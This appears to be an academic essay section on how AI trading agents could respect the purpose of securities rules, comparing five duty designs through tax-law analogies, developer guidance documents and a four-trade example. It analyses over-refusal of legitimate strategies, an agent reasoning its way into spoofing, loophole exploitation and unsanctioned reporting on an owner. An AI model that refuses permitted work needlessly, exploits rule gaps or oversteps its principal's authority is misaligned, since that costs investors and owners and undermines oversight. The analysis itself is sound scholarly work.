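An agent that respects a rule's purpose has to know what that purpose is. The aims of securities law conflict, and even simple rules can be unclear. In 1958 Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule obviously covers a car, but it might not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt, where judges have to consider what the rule should achieve.

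The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some residents want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule bans it. Fuller concluded that readers can't apply even a plain word without some idea of what the rule is for.

The ban might be meant to keep the park quiet, safe, or free of fumes. An electric motorbike defeats only one of these purposes, so an agent told to respect "the purpose" could let it in or keep it out. This is a serious objection to a duty that covers every rule and every possible purpose. But Fuller's truck is a problem for textualist agents too, because reading "vehicle" literally would lead them to ban a memorial.

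Some cases are also clear even when a law's exact purpose is uncertain. If someone builds a loud, fast petrol-driven sled and argues that it isn't a vehicle because it has no wheels, the sled still defeats every plausible purpose of the ban on vehicles. An agent could decline to act in clear cases like this and leave the others to its principal. The Robinhood deal likewise defeats every plausible purpose of best execution. Sniping does not defeat the purpose of the trade-through rule as clearly, so a duty limited to clear cases would probably still allow most latency arbitrage.

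### Making law without authority

No one elected or appointed an AI agent to decide what a rule is for. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in courts. Judge Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. The paper warns that a model's answer looks like a fact but hides rival readings, and so cuts short the argument that makes a court's decision legitimate. In trading there may be no argument at all, because the agent acts on its own decision and trading continues.

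The danger is greatest when an agent uses a law's purpose to excuse itself from a rule. Courts sometimes make exceptions on this basis, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Kirby* (1868) when it held that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to a sheriff who had arrested a mail carrier for murder. A trading agent that reasoned this way could decide that the ban on spoofing exists to protect honest traders, and then spoof the firms that trade ahead of pension funds. An agent should therefore use purpose only to add limits on its own conduct, and leave exceptions to courts and regulators.

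An agent that declines a trade binds nobody else, so it makes law only in a weak sense. This answer is less convincing when thousands of agents decline the same kind of trade. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which many agents share the same legal views because they are built on a few underlying models. A developer could at least publish how its model interprets a rule, so that customers could object and regulators could correct the interpretation.

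Hernandez Delgado suspects that using law to guide AI agents defeats its own purpose. An agent that follows the letter of the law will tend to look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't prohibit. An agent that follows the spirit needs moral or social judgement to work out what the spirit is, which "collapses back into value alignment" and brings back the disputes that law was supposed to avoid.

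This is half right. Deciding how broadly to state a law's purpose does involve values, and no set of documents can change that. But an agent can check its view of Rule 105's purpose against the SEC's explanation of the rule and the cases that apply it, while it has no comparable record for checking its view of what is fair. Following a law's purpose therefore keeps some of the advantage that law has over a company's own list of values, though less than following the text does.

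### The cost of refusing too much

Most lawful trading strategies are not loopholes, so even a fairly accurate agent could refuse many legitimate ones. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 strategies, of which 20 defeat the purpose of a rule. If it recognised 90% of those 20 and wrongly suspected 5% of the rest, it would refuse 18 loopholes and 49 legitimate strategies. If it recognised only 37% of the loopholes, which is the average share of its own loopholes that Liu's model flagged, it would catch about seven and still refuse the 49 legitimate strategies.

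Some of those refusals would hurt the investors the duty is supposed to protect. An agent asked in 2015 to design IEX's speed bump might have declined, because the SEC had not yet accepted that a slightly delayed quote was consistent with the trade-through rule's purposes. An overly cautious agent might also mistake an ordinary purchase for predation and not offer to buy from a fund that has to sell.

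Whether the duty does more good than harm depends on how the damage from a loophole compares with the profit and services lost through a mistaken refusal. If a loophole costs investors $1 million and a mistaken refusal costs $10,000 in total, the 90% agent prevents $18 million of harm at a cost of $490,000, provided nobody else uses the loopholes it leaves alone. If a loophole costs investors only $10,000, the agent prevents just $180,000 of harm at the same cost, which is a net loss. The duty is therefore easier to defend for strategies that could do serious damage than for every small gap in a rulebook.

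### Exposing a gap by using it

Someone who exploits a loophole may help the public by revealing it. Authorities closed many of the real loopholes in Liu's collection after people exposed them this way. An agent that does not use a loophole might leave it open for a less scrupulous trader.

But an agent can expose a gap without profiting from it. Kolt and colleagues suggest using AI systems to test laws for loopholes and help patch them, much as security researchers test software. Sadler and Sherburn's test simulated this work by asking models to review draft legislation for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes another method, in which a language model helps translate tax law into logical rules that a conventional program can check for contradictions. The method still depended on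 people in that study, because GPT-4o struggled to find a contradiction without an expert's guidance.

A trader who profits from a loophole has reason to hide it, and in Schneier's scenario nobody else could understand it well enough to complain. Exploiting a loophole is therefore most likely to alert regulators when it is done crudely or causes losses too large to ignore. Reporting the loophole costs investors much less, though regulators may give a report less attention. An agent that reported a loophole and kept using it would give the same warning, but investors would keep losing money until the regulator acted.

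## Forms a duty to respect purpose could take, tried on one trading agent

An agent that reports a loophole instead of using it already gives some weight to the law's purpose. A developer could require less than that, or much more. The five designs below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each adds to the one before it.

1. Interpretation only: the agent considers a rule's purpose when the wording is unclear, and otherwise follows the wording.
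2. Disclosure: the agent tells its principal, and perhaps the regulator, when a profit depends on a gap in a rule.
3. Refusal in clear cases: the agent declines a trade that plainly defeats a rule's purpose, unless lawmakers or regulators have knowingly allowed it.
4. Strict refusal: the agent declines any trade that it thinks defeats a rule's purpose, even if the case is arguable or regulators know about the practice.
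5. General moral limits: the agent declines trades that wrong other people badly enough, whatever the law says about them.

The forms of the duty lead to different responses to the $49,000 trade before a share offering, in which the agent used a dealer's options to get round Rule 105's limit on short selling. An agent that only interprets the rule makes the trade, because it has sold nothing short. A disclosing agent tells its owner that the profit exists only because the rule leaves out options, and lets the owner decide. An agent that refuses in clear cases checks whether the SEC considered options when it wrote the rule, and declines if the SEC did not. An agent under strict refusal declines whatever the SEC thought about options. An agent with general moral limits would have to ask whether it is wrong to push down the price a company gets for its new shares, even if Rule 105 did not exist.

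A disclosing agent needs a test for when a profit "depends on a gap", since a new law could abolish almost any profit. One workable test is whether an existing rule bans another way of doing the same thing to the same people. The options trade meets this test, but sniping doesn't, because no rule bans a slower or clumsier version of it.

An interpretation-only duty fits most easily into existing legal practice. Kolt and colleagues say a developer must choose which country's law the system should follow, which areas of law, and how to interpret them. For interpretation, they suggest borrowing lawyers' formal tools, such as the standard rules for reading statutes and comparison with decided cases. They doubted that the AI systems of early 2026 could use theories of interpretation based on broad principles such as justice and fairness, though they expected this to improve. That doubt is a bigger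 problem for the stronger designs.

### Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax authorities have much longer experience than AI developers with people who look for gaps in rules, and some of their remedies resemble these designs. Since 2004, British law has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to tell HMRC, the tax authority, how the schemes work. This duty of disclosure gives Parliament a chance to close a gap early.

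Britain's general anti-abuse rule, enacted in 2013, resembles a duty to refuse in clear cases. It lets HMRC, the tax authority, cancel the tax advantage from an abusive arrangement, meaning one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if a reasonable person could disagree. The judge has to consider the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the scheme used contrived steps, and whether it was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

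HMRC has to prove that the scheme was abusive. Under the statute, evidence that the scheme followed an established practice HMRC had accepted also counts in the taxpayer's favour. A trading agent might similarly count it in a practice's favour that the SEC has studied it and left it alone.

HMRC must ask an independent panel for an opinion before it uses the rule, and courts must take that opinion into account. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme to reward people at a company with gold bullion. It has issued few since, nearly all in HMRC's favour. This might mean the rule deters most abusive schemes, or only that HMRC saves it for easy cases. Nobody can count the schemes that people abandoned because of it. In 2014 Parliament also let HMRC collect disputed tax up front, so even a clear fall in avoidance would not show which measure had worked.

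The US economic substance doctrine, which grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering*, is stricter. Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If the transaction fails either test, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and, even if they acted in good faith, pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not disclose the transaction.

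Tax officials were slow to use the doctrine after 2010. From 2011 to 2022, examiners needed a senior executive's approval to raise it. In 2023 a federal court in Colorado applied it against Liberty Global, a telecoms company that had used a gap in the 2017 tax reform to shield a gain of about $2.4 billion. The judge saw no need to decide separately whether the doctrine was relevant to the transaction, but the US Tax Court held in 2025 that a court must decide this first. It is therefore still unclear when the doctrine applies, 15 years after Congress defined it.

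The American test is hard to transfer to trading. A tax court can set aside the tax saving and ask whether there was any other reason for the transaction, but a trading firm's legitimate purpose is profit, which is also what it gets from a loophole. The agent would have to know which part of its profit to leave out. For manipulation, the test from *Masri* leaves out the profit from moving the price. For other loopholes, someone would have to work out a similar test for each rule.

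The British test transfers better because it mainly limits how often the agent refuses. Suppose the earlier agent, which considered 1,000 strategies, was using strict refusal. Suppose also that under a double reasonableness test it would have refused only 60% of the loopholes, but also only 0.5% of the legitimate strategies. Each mistaken refusal still costs $10,000.

| | Strict refusal | Refusal in clear cases |
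|---|---|---|
| Loopholes refused, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Legitimate strategies refused, out of 980 | 49 | 5 |
| Net benefit if each loophole costs investors $10,000 | −$310,000 | $70,000 |
| Net benefit if each loophole costs investors $1 million | $17.5 million | $11.95 million |

With these invented figures, strict refusal does better once a typical loophole costs investors more than about $73,000. A developer could therefore set a lower threshold for refusing strategies that might do serious damage, and let the agent's principal decide whether to use small, arguable loopholes.

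### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models, is closest to general moral limits. It compares the model to a contractor who does what clients ask but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues expect the model to refuse a business's instruction to behave illegally. They also want it to take care when helping people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", which is a fair description of some order anticipation.

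An agent can sometimes take care without refusing. Askell and colleagues want the model to weigh the benefits of an action against the likely harm, and to consider how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how much difference the model's own part makes. When the model negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. They also hold the model to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is asked to do. An agent that was told only to make money and devised a predatory strategy itself would therefore have less of an excuse than one whose owner had ordered that strategy.

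OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The first version, published in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the rule "Comply with applicable laws". OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the top level of rules, which users cannot override, now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws".

The new version also has a long discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of people's instructions to the model, though not of statutes. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has added that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An owner could use this as an anti-avoidance rule for its instructions. If a firm told its agent not to profit from pushing down the price of a share offering, the agent should not then do so through a dealer's options, even though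 Rule 105 might allow it.

OpenAI asks its models to minimise harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and to act with care, which includes attending to those affected and following professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Professional norms would not help a slow investor much, since trading firms consider sniping normal. OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". It prefers that the model warn people and let them decide, which is closer to disclosure than to refusal. Users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults of this kind, with firm limits only where people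 need protection.

None of this guidance tells a model what to do about a gap in a securities rule. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the revision, OpenAI asks for good judgment where instructions run out, and for faithfulness to human intent and oversight. A trading agent that has found a loophole may have to choose between that judgment and that faithfulness. On a plain reading, an agent built on OpenAI's model would probably tell its owner about the gap and then do as the owner wished if the trade was lawful, while one built on Anthropic's would be somewhat more likely to decline. This prediction is based on the companies' documents, and both companies concede that their models do not always behave as described. Anthropic also notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution, and a trading firm might well want a specialised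 model.

### Four trades

Suppose a trading agent works for a company that owns both a trading firm and a retail broker. The agent can take a market maker's stale quote and make $30. It can buy ahead of a pension fund, which is not a client, and make $1,000. It can also send a customer's order to wholesaler A, which pays the broker 20 cents, when wholesaler B would save the customer 50 cents.

The fourth opportunity is a gap in an invented rule, and no regulator has noticed it. An exchange lets small investors' orders trade before professionals' orders at the same price, and it treats any account that places fewer than 400 orders a day as a small investor's. Nobody who worked on the rule thought about firms with several accounts. The agent works out that the trading firm could open 20 accounts and place 250 orders of 100 shares a day from each. Because the agent is fast, its orders would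 usually be ahead of the real small investors' orders in the queue. The firm's lawyers agree that this breaks no rule.

Suppose the best bid is $20.00, the best ask is $20.02 and the shares are worth $20.01. Each day the agent buys 500,000 shares at $20.00 and makes $5,000. The small investors who would have bought those shares get tired of waiting and pay $20.02 instead, which is $10,000 more in total. Half of that is the agent's profit, and the other half goes to the people who sell to them.

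| | Stale quote | Pension fund's buying | Order routed for payment | Undiscovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation only | Trade | Trade | Decline | Trade |
| Disclosure | Trade | Trade | Decline | Tell the owner, who decides |
| Refusal in clear cases | Trade | Trade | Decline | Decline |
| Strict refusal | Depends on how broadly it states the purpose | Depends on how broadly it states the purpose | Decline | Decline |
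| General moral limits | Probably trade | Depends on the facts | Decline | Decline |
| Cost to the owner of declining | $30 | $1,000 | $0.20 | $5,000 a day |
| Benefit to the other side | $7.50 on average | $4,000, or nothing if another firm steps in | $0.50 | $10,000 a day, until someone else finds the gap |

The agent declines the routing payment under all five designs, although it involves the least money. A broker must use "reasonable diligence", a phrase so vague that the agent has to consider the duty's purpose even under the weakest design. That purpose is to get customers good prices, so the agent chooses wholesaler B.

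This verdict holds only if the agent has good evidence, before it sends the order, that B is cheaper. Avoiding every wholesaler that pays would be a mistake, since some brokers that take payments get excellent prices. The verdict also depends on whose law the agent follows. In Britain or Germany, where the payments are illegal, the agent would have to refuse the 20 cents even if wholesaler A had the better price.

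The designs disagree less about the stale quote than its reputation suggests. Regulators know about sniping, and it does not plainly defeat any rule's purpose, so an agent with any of the three weakest designs takes the $30. Under strict refusal, the answer depends on how broadly the agent describes the purpose of the trade-through rule, and better data on spreads would not settle how broad that description should be.

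An agent with general moral limits would also consider what declining the trade would achieve. If it holds back in a race it would have won, three equally fast rivals remain, so the market maker saves its $30 only one time in four, or $7.50 on average. Holding back therefore costs the agent's owner more than it gives anyone else.

Disputed facts matter most in the pension fund case. If another firm has spotted the same buying, the fund saves nothing when the agent declines to trade on it. How the agent's trading affects prices depends on whether the fund is well informed or just needs the shares. The agent usually cannot tell which, because a fund that hides its orders also hides why it is buying.

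Adding up the gains and losses does not help either, because each of the four trades only moves money from some people to others. An agent told to avoid trades that do more harm than good could not use these sums to identify them. It would need another reason to object, such as a breach of trust or a lasting effect on people's willingness to post quotes or do research. A broker's agent can see a breach of trust in a single order, but lasting effects show up only across many trades, so a regulator or the developer is better placed to judge them.

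### When no regulator has seen the gap

The designs differ most clearly in the case of the undiscovered gap. The exchange's rule exists to put small investors first, and the agent's plan puts a trading firm ahead of them. It is hard to think of a reasonable description of the rule's purpose that would fit the plan. The agent also has no regulator's decision to defer to.

Before relying on that, the agent should check that the gap is undiscovered. The exchange might have considered firms with several accounts and decided that a simple count of orders was good enough and cheap to run. If the exchange's filing or the public comments on it show this, an agent that refuses only in clear cases could go ahead, while one with strict refusal would still decline. An agent that wants the $5,000 has a reason to find such evidence convincing, so someone else should check it.

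Telling only the owner would give small investors little protection here. If the exchange needed 60 trading days to amend the rule after hearing of the problem, using the gap until then would earn the firm $300,000 and cost small investors $600,000. An owner who kept quiet could earn more than that. Telling the exchange or the SEC would protect investors sooner, but an agent that reported its owner's plans without permission would be disloyal, and it might have misread the rule. British tax law deals with the loyalty problem by making disclosure a legal duty that promoters know about in advance. A developer could similarly state in its terms which gaps the agent will report and to whom, so that a firm that objects can buy a different agent.

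An agent that declines to exploit a gap in an exchange's rules should also ask its owner for permission to report the gap, so that the exchange can fix it before a less scrupulous trader finds it.

Every design beyond interpretation depends on the agent noticing that it has found a loophole, and the model in Liu's experiment failed to notice most of the loopholes it found. An agent that did no better would use most of its loopholes in good faith, whether its rule was strict refusal or disclosure, and neither its owner nor the regulator would hear about them. A developer would therefore need a second system, not rewarded for profit, to review new strategies.
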